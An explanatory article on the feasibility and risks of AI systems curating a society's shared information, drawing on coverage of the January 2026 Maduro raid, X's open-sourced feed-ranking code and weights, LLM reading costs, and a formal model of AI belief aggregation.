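# AI curation of the information a whole society shares: feasibility and risks

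## What it means to curate a society's information

AI curation is the use of artificial intelligence to decide which items people see, in what order, and in whose words. Editors and broadcasters have long done this work by hand, but software now does much of it by ranking posts on social media and, more recently, by answering questions directly. The systems that answer questions use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, classify, summarise and write it. A few companies run the most popular of these systems, which raises the question of whether a central curator could emerge. A central curator would be one system, or several under one direction, that curates most of what a society's members see in common. Some writers hope that it would restore a common picture of events, while others fear that whoever directed it would decide what that picture contained.

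### One event, three readers

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. People got the news in different ways, which affected what they learned.

People who rely on a newspaper depend on its editors' decisions about when to publish. According to Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026), the New York Times and the Washington Post learned of the raid shortly before it was due to begin and, after the administration warned that a report could expose the troops, held the story for several hours. The account relies on two unnamed people; the Post declined to comment and the Times did not immediately respond. After the raid, a Post headline called it a "surprise strike", as the media-criticism group FAIR (2026) pointed out.

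A second person, scrolling through X, depended on a feed algorithm, the software that picks and orders posts for each user of a platform. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* that NewsGuard, which monitors the reliability of information, found seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos of the operation that together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days. Users also shared a picture of a soldier with a hooded prisoner, supposedly Maduro, but it dated from 2003 and showed Saddam Hussein. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, describe a video with over a million views that supposedly showed "huge crowds" supporting Maduro after the raid but came from a march the previous November. How much of the spread the ranking software caused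 can't be determined from the view counts, because Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who owns X, shared some of the misleading material with their own very large followings.

The third person asked an AI assistant, a product built on an LLM that answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that the magazine Wired tried this with the free versions of several assistants shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern that morning. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answered correctly, and Gemini cited 15 sources, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026).

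Old training data, which Wired blamed for the errors, cannot fully explain them. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave ChatGPT the same question two days later and got the right answer. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in that time. The likelier cause is the routing software that decides for each question whether to run a web search, which costs money and takes time. Companies do not disclose how this routing works. So whether a reader heard that Maduro was gone could depend on which product she used and on a routing decision she could not see.

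Curating information means deciding what people see, through four operations: selecting, ordering, summarising and writing. Selecting means letting an item through or holding it back, as the two newsrooms did on the Friday night, and includes taking down a post that has already been published. Ordering means putting some items ahead of others, which matters because few people read to the bottom. Summarising means compressing material, as Gemini did with its 15 sources, and the reader rarely learns what was left out. Writing means producing new text, where the choice between "strike", "invasion" and "kidnapping" affects how readers understand the event. Newspapers do all four, and so does an AI assistant, but the assistant does them in a single step and separately for each person who asks, so there is no front page for two readers to compare.

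### From scarce space to a single answer

A gatekeeper is a person, firm or system that decides whether material reaches an audience. In the 1940s the psychologist Kurt Lewin applied the word to the movement of news, and the journalism researcher David Manning White then studied an actual gatekeeper. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964), first published in 1950, followed the wire editor of a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 in an American Midwestern city. For one week in February 1949 the editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", kept every dispatch from the three news agencies that he did not print, and wrote his reason on it when he could remember one. He received roughly 12,400 column inches of copy that week and used 1,297, about a tenth.

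Some of the reasons were openly personal, such as "He's too Red". All three agencies sent a story in which an American cardinal complained about the coverage of a trial, and Mr. Gates rejected it three times, twice as propaganda. He later told White that he was prejudiced against a "publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". White concluded that news selection was highly subjective. But 640 of the 1,333 reasons he tallied were a lack of space or an item arriving too late, often with a note that Mr. Gates would otherwise have used the story. Mr. Gates had to leave stories out because space and time were limited, and his tastes influenced which ones.

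Having many local editors did not mean having many independent gatekeepers, however. Whitney (1982) cites a study by Gold and Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that all took their state, national and international news from a single Associated Press circuit. Gold and Simmons ranked 13 categories of news by their share of space on the wire and in the papers. The rankings had a coefficient of concordance of .915, where 1 means identical rankings. The editors could still prefer different stories within a category, but people at the wire service, unknown to Iowa readers, had already largely settled the balance between crime, politics and farming.

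The internet removed the shortage of space. *Aggregator's AI Risk*, a 2024 essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, describes how this shifted power over what people read. Owners of printing presses had held that power because presses were expensive. Once anyone could publish at almost no cost, readers faced far more material than they could get through, and power passed to the companies that helped them find things, above all Google and Facebook. Gatekeeping survived through ranking, since hardly anyone will see a post that a feed algorithm places five-thousandth, even though it is public.

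Assistants change the arrangement again, because the user no longer gets a list. Stratechery calls AI "the anti-printing press" because it reduces everything published to one answer. Some evidence suggests that people stop at that answer. *Are you there Grok?*, an essay in The Argument, cites a Pew Research Center study of browsing in March 2025. Users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the search results, and they ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the difference, since the searches that produce them may also be the ones that need only a short answer.

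### Two worries that pull against each other

One worry is that a society's shared understanding will fragment. That understanding consists of the facts and accounts of events that most members accept and know that others accept. Knowing that others accept them matters because two people can argue about whether the raid was justified only if each can assume the other knows it happened. Without effective gatekeepers, false and true versions circulate side by side, and people may stop believing either. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien interviewed, thought that someone who had seen five fake pictures of Maduro in custody might decide that all such pictures were fake, including the real ones.

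The other worry is that a gatekeeper good enough to keep out the fakes, and popular enough for nearly everyone to use, could also keep out other things.

Solving the first problem could cause the second. An essay in The Argument suggests that a handful of AI systems may be restoring a shared view of reality, as users of X ask the assistant Grok thousands of times a day whether a claim is true. The philosopher Dan Williams, whom Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, likewise expects LLMs to shift influence back towards experts. The Argument's explanation for the shared view is that many people consult the same few systems, whose makers train them on overlapping data. That reliance would also let whoever directs such a system influence all of its users at once, and the essay leaves open who that will be. A shared answer can be false, too. If everybody had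 relied on ChatGPT on the morning of 3 January, they would have wrongly agreed that there had been no raid.

Personalisation may not solve the problem, because it could reinforce people's separate pictures of the world and still leave one firm in control of them all. Stratechery proposes that companies fit an assistant's standing instructions to each user's interests, and concedes that this would feed some users' wrong beliefs back to them more efficiently than today. Caswell, in *On the cusp of abundance?*, is more hopeful. He imagines a billionaire who hires some 200 journalists to work for her alone, including a "curation editor" who decides what she sees according to her mood and free time, and then suggests that AI agents could offer something similar to hundreds of millions of people. But a single firm that ran all of those private newsrooms could give every one of them the same instruction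 about one subject, and readers would find it hard to notice because they would have no common front page.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Several separately owned assistants might give the same account of an event because each had checked it against good reporting. A shared understanding needs this kind of agreement. From the outside, it can look just like agreement that comes from a common owner or common training data, and the difference shows only when the evidence conflicts with the owner's interests.

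### How much control, and over what

"Controlling what people think" covers several achievements of very different size. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

| Level of control | What the curator achieves | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nudging | Some opinions move a little, on average | People with an altered feed or altered answers differ slightly from a comparison group |
| 2. Setting topics | The curator settles which subjects people discuss | Public discussion follows changes in the prominence of a subject |
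| 3. Hiding a fact | Most people never learn of something | Most people are unaware of a fact that is well known elsewhere |
| 4. Deciding beliefs | Most people believe what the curator chooses | Majority opinion follows the curator's line, even when that line changes |

Each level is more ambitious than the last but not always harder to achieve, because difficulty also depends on how long the effect must last. If Semafor's sources are right, the two American newspapers helped keep one fact from the public for a few hours, until Trump announced the capture. That was a brief case of the third level, and it does not show that the same papers could have determined what Americans thought of the raid a month later. A tiny average shift in an experiment also does not show that curation is harmless, because an experiment that changes what a few thousand people see cannot measure what happens when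 everyone around them sees the same thing.

### What feasibility requires

A central curator is feasible only if it can read the material, it reaches most people, exposure changes what they believe, and rivals and evasion do not undo the effect.

Mr. Gates is a useful small-scale example. He could barely get through the material, working until one in the morning. His paper went to 30,000 households in a city of 100,000 people, but White did not measure whether his selection changed anyone's beliefs. White also wondered whether an editor could play down a story that the local radio station was promoting heavily or that rival papers from nearby cities were bringing into town. AI relaxes the first condition, being able to read the material, because software can read far more than one person. But access to material does not guarantee its use. ChatGPT could search the web on 3 January and still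 answered as if the raid had not taken place.

The levels of control depend on these conditions to different degrees. Hiding a fact takes hardly any persuasion, because people cannot believe what they have never heard, but it requires nearly complete coverage, and one trusted rival can undo it by revealing the fact. A nudge can work even with many competing sources. Deciding what most people believe requires all four conditions to hold at once for years.

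Stratechery offers a reason to doubt the fourth. It argues that no single answer can please everybody, so users who dislike an assistant's moral outlook will switch to another, and a company whose business depends on serving everyone can't risk losing them. This argument is strongest when the slant is visible, as it was when Google's Gemini drew historically absurd pictures and caused a public outcry. It is much weaker when an assistant omits information, because users who never learn that a story existed have no reason to switch. Where a government blocks the alternatives, they may also have no other assistant to switch to.

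### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Experiments can test whether the third condition is met. Many of them, especially in the United States, measure affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually use a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party or its supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who gives her own side 75 and the other side 25 has a gap of 50 points.

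To compare results across studies, researchers often convert points into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores typically vary around the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average gap in a group with an ordinary feed is 50 points and the standard deviation is 25. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the group have gaps between 25 and 75. A second group, assigned at random to a different feed, ends the study with an average gap of 48. The effect is 2 points, or 0.08 SD (2 divided by 25). The average member of the second group would be at about the 47th percentile of the first group, instead of the 50th. A shift of 0.12 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also 0.08 SD.

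An effect size in standard deviations can also mislead. The same 2 points would be 0.13 SD in a more uniform sample with a standard deviation of 15, even though nobody's feelings had changed any more. An average of 2 points may mean that everyone cooled or warmed slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 20 points and the rest stayed put. The thermometer also measures only warmth, so it would show no change if someone came to believe something false about a raid in Caracas but felt the same about the other party.

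## How an AI feed works and what it would cost to read everything

A central curator would have to process everything that people publish. We can see how software attempts this at the social network X, which has released much of the code behind For You, the feed that users see first when they open the app. The company published part of the code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and released a large update in September 2025. In January 2026 it opened a second repository with a rewritten system, and on 13 August 2026 it added the numbers that set how much a like or a reply counts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* cites TechCrunch's estimate that the August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger.

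### From millions of posts to thirty-five

X builds the feed when the user requests it. A program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. X relies mainly on Phoenix, a machine-learning model, for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Phoenix first finds candidates and later ranks them.

Phoenix finds candidate posts by representing each user and each post as a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that a user's list resembles the lists of posts she is likely to react to. A simple way to measure resemblance is to multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For a user with the list (0.9, 0.1), a post with (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a post with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the system would fetch the first. Real lists are far longer, and their entries have no readable meaning such as "football". An older component,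 SimClusters, does something similar with communities of accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2025 version sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities.

Most of the selection happens in this search. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes a cut from millions of posts to a small sample. Bekavac and Mayer put the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, puts it at a few thousand. A post outside the pool cannot appear, however well it would have ranked, and the user cannot tell that it is missing.

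X then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted. Antipov says it also removes posts older than 48 hours, a limit that was also in the 2025 code, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the newer code sets different age limits for different sources. Phoenix scores the remaining posts. X sends the 50 highest-scoring posts to a final check and shows 35, with the extra 15 included to replace any that the check removes.

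The last check determines whether X may show a post at all. It includes 26 tests that X skips when the user follows the author. One of the 26 uses a spam detector that X has tuned to catch nearly all spam, so it also catches a fair number of innocent posts. X accepts those errors when it recommends posts from strangers, but not when the user has chosen to follow the author. A writer can therefore keep getting reactions from her followers while her posts disappear from everyone else's feed.

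Some of these rules have little to do with spam. The August code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law. Antipov also found a label for emergency use only, which puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Whoever controls a label like that could remove a subject from the feed without changing the ranking model.

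### The score

Phoenix does not predict whether a post is good, or even whether it is relevant. It makes about sixty separate predictions about one user and one post, such as the probability that she will like it, reply to it or report it, and the number of seconds she will spend looking at it. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

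Each p is the prediction for one reaction, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Each second of viewing counts 0.004. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting her and −234 for reporting the post.

Suppose Phoenix makes these predictions about three invented posts for one user. The first score uses the published weights. The second uses the same weights, except that the weight of a reply is 1 instead of 5.

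| Invented post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Viewing time | Score, reply = 5 | Score, reply = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry accusation against a politician | 4% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 5 s | 0.233 (first) | 0.073 (third) |
| Explanation of a new tax | 3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0% | 20 s | 0.175 (second) | 0.159 (first) |
| Photograph of a dog | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3 s | 0.157 (third) | 0.137 (second) |

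Under the published weights, the accusation scores 0.02 for the like, 0.20 for the reply, 0.04 for the link, −0.047 for the report and 0.02 for the viewing time. Most of its score comes from the chance of a reply, so it drops from first place to last when an engineer lowers the weight on replies. This one change would apply to every user of the feed. The predictions are the same in both columns, and nobody has deleted a post or written a rule about politics.

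The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms often change these weights. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 likes. It now counts as much as ten.

The large negative weight for reports is multiplied by the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, and does not count reports that other people have made. On average, that probability is more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. Many people misread the weights, dividing the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the day after the release. A mass-reporting campaign doesn't subtract a fixed amount from a post's score, although it could still affect the post through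 moderation or the model's later training.

X adjusts the scores before it settles the order. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which would bring the angry accusation down to 0.175, level with the tax explanation. It also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, multiplying each by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already ranked above it. The second post therefore keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. The system may also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the 15th or 16th place. A final step spreads similar posts apart.

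Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led the system to show more of the same. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that his remedy was "a 15x boost" to the reply prediction for posts by friends. The code seems to apply a smaller boost. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when the reader and the poster follow each other and the post is an original one, for a total of 20, or four times the usual weight.

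In October 2026 Elon Musk announced two more changes aimed at reading time: a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will look at a post, and a search model trained to find posts that people read to the end. Better predictions can reorder a feed even if the weights stay the same. If the new model predicted that our user would spend 40 seconds on the tax explanation instead of 20, the explanation's score would rise from 0.175 to 0.255 and overtake the accusation's. But Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that an outrageous story can hold attention as well as a useful one. X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* adds that Musk's post does not establish whether all users have them yet.

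### A model of behaviour and a model of language

Phoenix is a separate model from Grok, the LLM that X's users can talk to, although press accounts often say that Grok now chooses the posts. The confusion is understandable, because Musk said in May 2025 that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm, and the description that X published with its 2026 code calls Phoenix a "Grok-based transformer". A transformer is a type of neural network that learns how the items in a sequence relate to one another. In an LLM the items are pieces of text. X's engineers adapted the transformer code from an early open version of Grok for recommendation, where the sequence is the user's history of reactions.

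Phoenix therefore learns that people who replied to certain posts tend to reply to certain others. It can accurately rank an article about a raid on Caracas for a given user without representing whether the raid took place. An LLM that reads the article could compare it with other reports, sort it by subject, or apply a plain-language instruction such as "hide posts that criticise the central bank". A curator who cares about what posts mean, and not only about what people do with them, needs a system that reads them.

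X also has a system that labels posts, working alongside the ranker. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 annotations that Grok can attach to each post. They include labels for spam, gore and low quality, a "slop" score, and a label for political inclination with values such as left, right and neutral. Four filters can remove posts based on Grok's labels. The system is off by default in the published code, and outsiders can't see whether X turns it on in production. According to a comment in the code, the political label is used only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the system can record how many left- and right-labelled posts it has served to each user.

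Other companies are moving in the same direction. On Meta's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was working to merge LLMs with the recommendation systems of Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

How well an LLM sorts political material depends partly on what the label means. Spam labels can be checked against at least a rough truth, but labels for political leaning are usually checked against human judges, who disagree among themselves. A high score may therefore only mean that the model reproduces the judges' assumptions. Bekavac and Mayer cite research finding that LLMs have political biases that carry over into the detection of hate speech and misinformation, and they describe moderation by LLM as still prone to error. X's release doesn't define Grok's labels or give their error rates.

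Even a small error rate matters at this scale. Suppose one post in a hundred breaks a rule, and a classifier is 95% accurate both on posts that break the rule and on posts that don't. Out of 100 million posts, it would catch 950,000 of the million that broke the rule, but it would also flag 4.95 million of the 99 million that didn't. About five in every six flagged posts would not have broken the rule.

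### What outsiders can check

X has published only one of the two sets of numbers called "weights". One is a short list that engineers choose for the score formula. The other is the trained parameters inside Phoenix, which it learned from users' behaviour and uses to make its predictions. In January 2026 X withheld both, along with the training data, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. In August it published the score formula's weights and the code for training Phoenix. An anonymous guide to the repository, *What's missing*, lists the live trained parameters as still absent, along with the instructions that X gives its content-reading system. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations, so that spammers could not learn to evade them.

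The missing parameters matter because much of what engineers once wrote as rules is now inside the model. The 2023 code multiplied a post's score by 4 if its author had a blue checkmark and the viewer followed her, and by 2 if the viewer did not. After Twitter began to sell the checkmark, anyone who could read the code could see that users could pay for reach. Bekavac and Mayer found no such multiplier at work in the 2025 version. Instead, the checkmark was one of the inputs to the ranking model, which might use it to rank the author's posts higher or lower, or give it no weight. X's engineers say they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the rewritten 2026 system, in a passage quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

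Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that a bias towards right-wing and conspiratorial content has moved from the source code into the trained model, which learned to favour whatever provokes reactions. This is plausible, but reading the code cannot confirm it. Experiments on users can measure the feed's effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2023 feed moved opinion in a conservative direction. Such experiments cannot by themselves show whether the cause was the search for candidate posts, the predictions or the weights.

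An outsider with the trained parameters could at least test Phoenix by changing one fact about a post and seeing how its score changes. An LLM's label is harder to test because the same model may label the same post differently on a second run. The name of a label is also weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer mention Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which reports that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist". According to files that a third party posted online, the list includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Meta may have had an ordinary commercial or legal reason, but few people would guess from the word "safety" that the list contained three major news organisations.

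It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that X let outside researchers train and run Phoenix themselves before the August release. That shows that the published code works, but not that the same code, with the same settings, produces the feed on anyone's phone.

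### The price of reading

Companies that sell access to LLMs charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that people publish 100 million posts a day, that a post averages 100 tokens, and that a small model costs 0.10 dollars per million tokens. The model would read 10 billion tokens a day, at a cost of 1,000 dollars. If a person needed ten seconds per post, the same job would take nearly 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

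All three inputs are round assumptions, and the cost rises in proportion to each. The estimate also leaves out some expenses. If every post went to the model with 1,000 tokens of instructions on what counts as spam or incitement, the bill would be 11,000 dollars a day. The model's answers also cost money, and images and video take more computing than short texts. But even at a hundred times the first estimate, a year of reading would cost 36.5 million dollars, less than the 120 million euros the European Commission fined X in December 2025.

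Having the LLM read separately for each person would cost far more. Social Media Today's *X Adds New Features, Claims Record User Engagement* puts X's reported number of users at 600 million. If the model read 1,700 candidate posts afresh for each user, it would process 102 trillion tokens. At the same price, refreshing everyone's feed once would cost $10.2 million, and many people refresh several times a day. The actual cost would be lower because not all 600 million users open the app on any given day, but it would still be thousands of times the cost of reading each post once.

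Engineers avoid most of this expense by dividing the work. A cheap model such as Phoenix can do the first ranking, and an LLM can then read only the 50 best posts, which would cut the cost of the refresh to 300,000 dollars. Caching, or storing results for later use, saves even more. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, Grok labels a post once, and the system looks up the stored label whenever it considers showing the post to somebody. The cost of the LLM then depends on the number of posts, not the number of readers.

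X also caches the ranking, keeping up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. A user who refreshes within that time usually gets a feed drawn from those posts. This works because Phoenix scores each candidate independently, so a score remains usable when the rest of the pool changes. If someone refreshes four times in three minutes, the system would run roughly one round of scoring instead of four.

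A stored label can go out of date, though. An LLM with no access to news might have labelled the first posts about Maduro's capture as false, much as ChatGPT did that morning. The feed would then have kept holding those posts back after Trump confirmed the capture, until somebody ran the model again.

By these estimates, it would cost a central curator less to control what everyone sees than to serve each person individually. A rule that applies to everybody, such as keeping a certain subject out of all feeds, requires reading each post once. Matching material to what each person already knows, or summarising the day in her own terms, requires a separate reading for each person. A government or company with a modest budget could have a small model read every public post today, but the estimates don't show whether that model would judge the posts well.

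### How much one feed reaches

Six hundred million users would be about 7% of the world's population, and most of them do not spend long on X. In January 2026, Bier wrote in a reply he later deleted that the average user views 20 to 30 posts a day. Social Media Today found that surprisingly low, since a person can skim twenty posts in under a minute. It contrasted the figure with TikTok's claim that its users spend 100 minutes a day in the app. If Bier's figure is right, the average user does not reach the end of one batch of 35 in a day, though the average could include a minority who scroll for hours.

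The fewer posts each person sees, the more power the ranking has over those who rely on it. Mr. Gates, the wire editor in White's study, printed about a tenth of the copy he received. A user who sees 25 posts out of an assumed 100 million sees one in four million. She cannot check that selection by reading further, the way a sceptical newspaper reader might once have checked an editor's choices by buying a second paper.

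The same figures show how much lies outside the feed. People also learn of events from television, radio, private messages and conversation, and changing X's weights does not reorder any of these. The feed does influence some of them indirectly. Among the ordinary reactions, copying a link has the largest positive weight, so Phoenix favours posts that people are likely to share in a group chat or an email. X can delete the post behind the link, but it cannot control what the sender writes with it or what others in the group say after reading it.

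## Formal models of one system that pools and returns beliefs

People talk about what they read, and some of what they write online becomes training data for the AI systems that answer other people's questions. This creates a feedback loop in which an AI system learns from beliefs that its own earlier answers helped to form. Nobody has watched this loop run for long across a whole society, so researchers have built mathematical models of it. They can use these models to see which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and therefore what would be worth measuring. They can't use them to forecast what will happen in any country, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in the models.

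### Adding an AI to a network of people

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the DeGroot model, a standard model of how opinions spread. Suppose a society's members want to know how many thousand people joined a march. Each person saw part of the crowd and starts with a guess, and nobody gets more evidence. In each round, every person replaces her belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people she listens to. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, the beliefs normally converge on one number, the consensus.

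The model then adds an AI aggregator, a system that pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Three equations describe it:

m(t) = α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t)

a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × m(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (weighted average belief of the people i listens to) + βᵢ × a(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is person i's belief in round t, a(t) is the AI's answer, and m(t) is the mixture of beliefs that the AI learns from. The training weights α set how much each person counts in that mixture. They add up to 1 but can be very unequal, because some people post more than others or a company adjusts its data. ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps in each round, so a high ρ means slow updating. β is how much a person relies on the AI instead of the people around her.

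To judge the outcome, Acemoglu and colleagues use the plain average of everyone's starting guesses. That average is the best estimate anyone could make, because all the guesses are equally reliable and none leans systematically high or low. The learning gap is the distance between this average and the consensus:

learning gap = |consensus − average of all starting guesses|

The AI improves learning if it makes the gap smaller than it would have been without the AI.

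### A worked example

This example follows from the paper's equations and agrees with its general formula for the consensus, but it does not appear in the paper. Suppose two-thirds of the population live in a city and guess, on average, that 60,000 people marched. The other third live in the countryside and guess 30,000 on average. The average of all the guesses is 50,000. Everyone listens equally to everyone, and everyone gives the AI's answer a weight of 0.2. City people write nearly all the posts, so the AI learns only from them.

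After one round of conversation, everyone believes 50, while the AI answers 60. In the next round people move a fifth of the way towards the AI, to 52. If ρ is 0.8, the AI also moves a fifth of the way towards them, to 58. One round later they stand at 53.2 and 56.8, and they eventually meet at 55. The general rule is:

consensus = true mean + w × (AI's weighted mean − true mean), with w = β / (1 − ρ + β)

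The true mean is the average of all the starting guesses (50), and the AI's weighted mean is the average with the training weights applied (60).

| Share of its old answer the AI keeps (ρ) | w | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (fast updating) | 0.20 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 55 |
| 0.98 (slow updating) | 0.91 | 59.1 |

In each round, people move a share β of the distance towards the AI, and the AI moves a share 1 − ρ of the distance towards them. Whoever moves less has more influence on the result, so the AI can have a large influence even if people rely on it little. If β were only 0.02 and ρ were 0.98, w would still be 0.5 and the consensus would still be 55, but reaching it would take longer. Halving the distance between people and the AI would take about 17 rounds.

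An owner who wanted everyone to believe 60 could set ρ to 1, so that the AI never learned from anybody. The whole population would then end up at 60, however little each person relied on the AI. Deciding what most people believe would be the most ambitious level of control. But the result depends on people giving the AI the same weight forever, even while it contradicts everyone they know. If they trusted it less each time it disagreed with their neighbours, the owner could lose his influence before beliefs had moved far.

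### Fast and slow updating

In the example, people would have reached the right answer on their own, so the AI could only do harm. Real networks are less even because people listen mostly to others like themselves, a tendency called homophily. Suppose a link between two people from the same region is ten times as likely as a link between city and countryside. Without AI, the guesses now converge on 53.3 instead of 50. City people make up 67% of the population but have 78% of the influence, because they mostly hear one another and are numerous enough to also reach the countryside. An AI might correct this error or add to it.

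The next table shows the same equations applied to this divided society. One AI weights the two regions by population, and the other gives the city 90% of the weight. In some cases everybody relies on the AI equally (β = 0.2), and in others city people rely on it heavily (0.9) while country people almost ignore it (0.05).

| Training weights | Who relies on the AI | Consensus, fast (ρ = 0.2) | Consensus, slow (ρ = 0.98) |
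|---|---|---|---|
| By population | Both regions equally | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| By population | Mainly the city | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| 90% city | Both regions equally | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| 90% city | Mainly the city | 53.7 | 56.8 |

With slow updating, the outcome depends almost entirely on the AI's weights. Whoever uses it, an AI with population weights ends within 0.3 of the right answer, 50, and one that favours the city ends at 56.8. With fast updating, the outcome also depends on the network and on who the users are. If mainly the city relies on the AI, population weights then lead to 46.0, which is further from 50 than the society would have been with no AI. Country people hardly listen to the AI in that case, so their beliefs barely move. The AI keeps passing those beliefs on to city people, who accept nearly all of its output.

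Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups of unequal size, which they call islands. They look for training weights that beat having no AI at every degree of homophily within a wide band and every combination of reliance levels in the two groups. Virtually no weights do so if ρ is below a certain threshold, but a range of weights does if ρ is above it. The threshold depends on the sizes of the groups and the width of the band, and is at least 0.5 in their proof. They compare the problem to model collapse, the deterioration of AI models that train on text written by AI.

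The test is severe, though, because the weights must work even when one group believes almost nothing but the AI and the other ignores it. They must also work across a wide range of homophily. If one group is twice as large as the other, that range has to include societies where links within a group are more than 40 times as likely as links between groups. Requiring such a wide range makes the proof easier, and the theorem may hold without it. According to an appendix, when the weights are set for a single society whose network and habits are fully known, some range of weights avoids harm at any speed. A fast-updating AI aggregator can therefore still be useful, but whoever sets the weights needs to know who listens to whom and who uses the product. A company serving a whole country is unlikely to know this precisely.

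Two further results about the weights apply when both groups rely on the AI equally. If the larger group gets too much weight (more than 80% when it is twice the size of the other), the AI always makes learning worse, and the learning gap widens as homophily rises. The gap also widens without the AI, so the part that the AI adds can shrink. When people rely on the AI only a little, giving most of the weight to the smaller group improves learning at moderate levels of homophily but worsens it at low and high ones. In a well-mixed society there is little majority influence to correct, so the extra weight overcorrects. In a very divided society the two groups hear too little of each other to offset the AI's tilt toward the smaller group.

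The case for slow updating also depends on the truth staying fixed. In this model, nothing new happens after people make their starting guesses, so an old answer is never out of date. But the facts in the news change, and an AI with a high ρ would have gone on denying Maduro's capture long after everyone else knew about it. A central curator would have to choose between learning quickly from a public it has already influenced and reporting real events late, a choice the model leaves out.

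Researchers could test the averaging rule by asking groups of volunteers to estimate quantities, letting them talk, and giving them an AI whose weights and speed the researchers control. If the rule holds, the final estimates should move towards the AI's weighted mean by roughly the share w. If people discount an AI that keeps repeating itself, the estimates should move less, especially when ρ is high.

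### One aggregator or several specialised ones

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to two topics, each known firsthand on only one island. For example, city people might know about rents and country people about harvests. The paper compares one global aggregator with two local ones. Each local aggregator learns about its topic from the island that knows it, and that island relies on the aggregator more than the other island does. The paper's examples of local aggregators include newspapers, professional bodies and AI models trained on local information.

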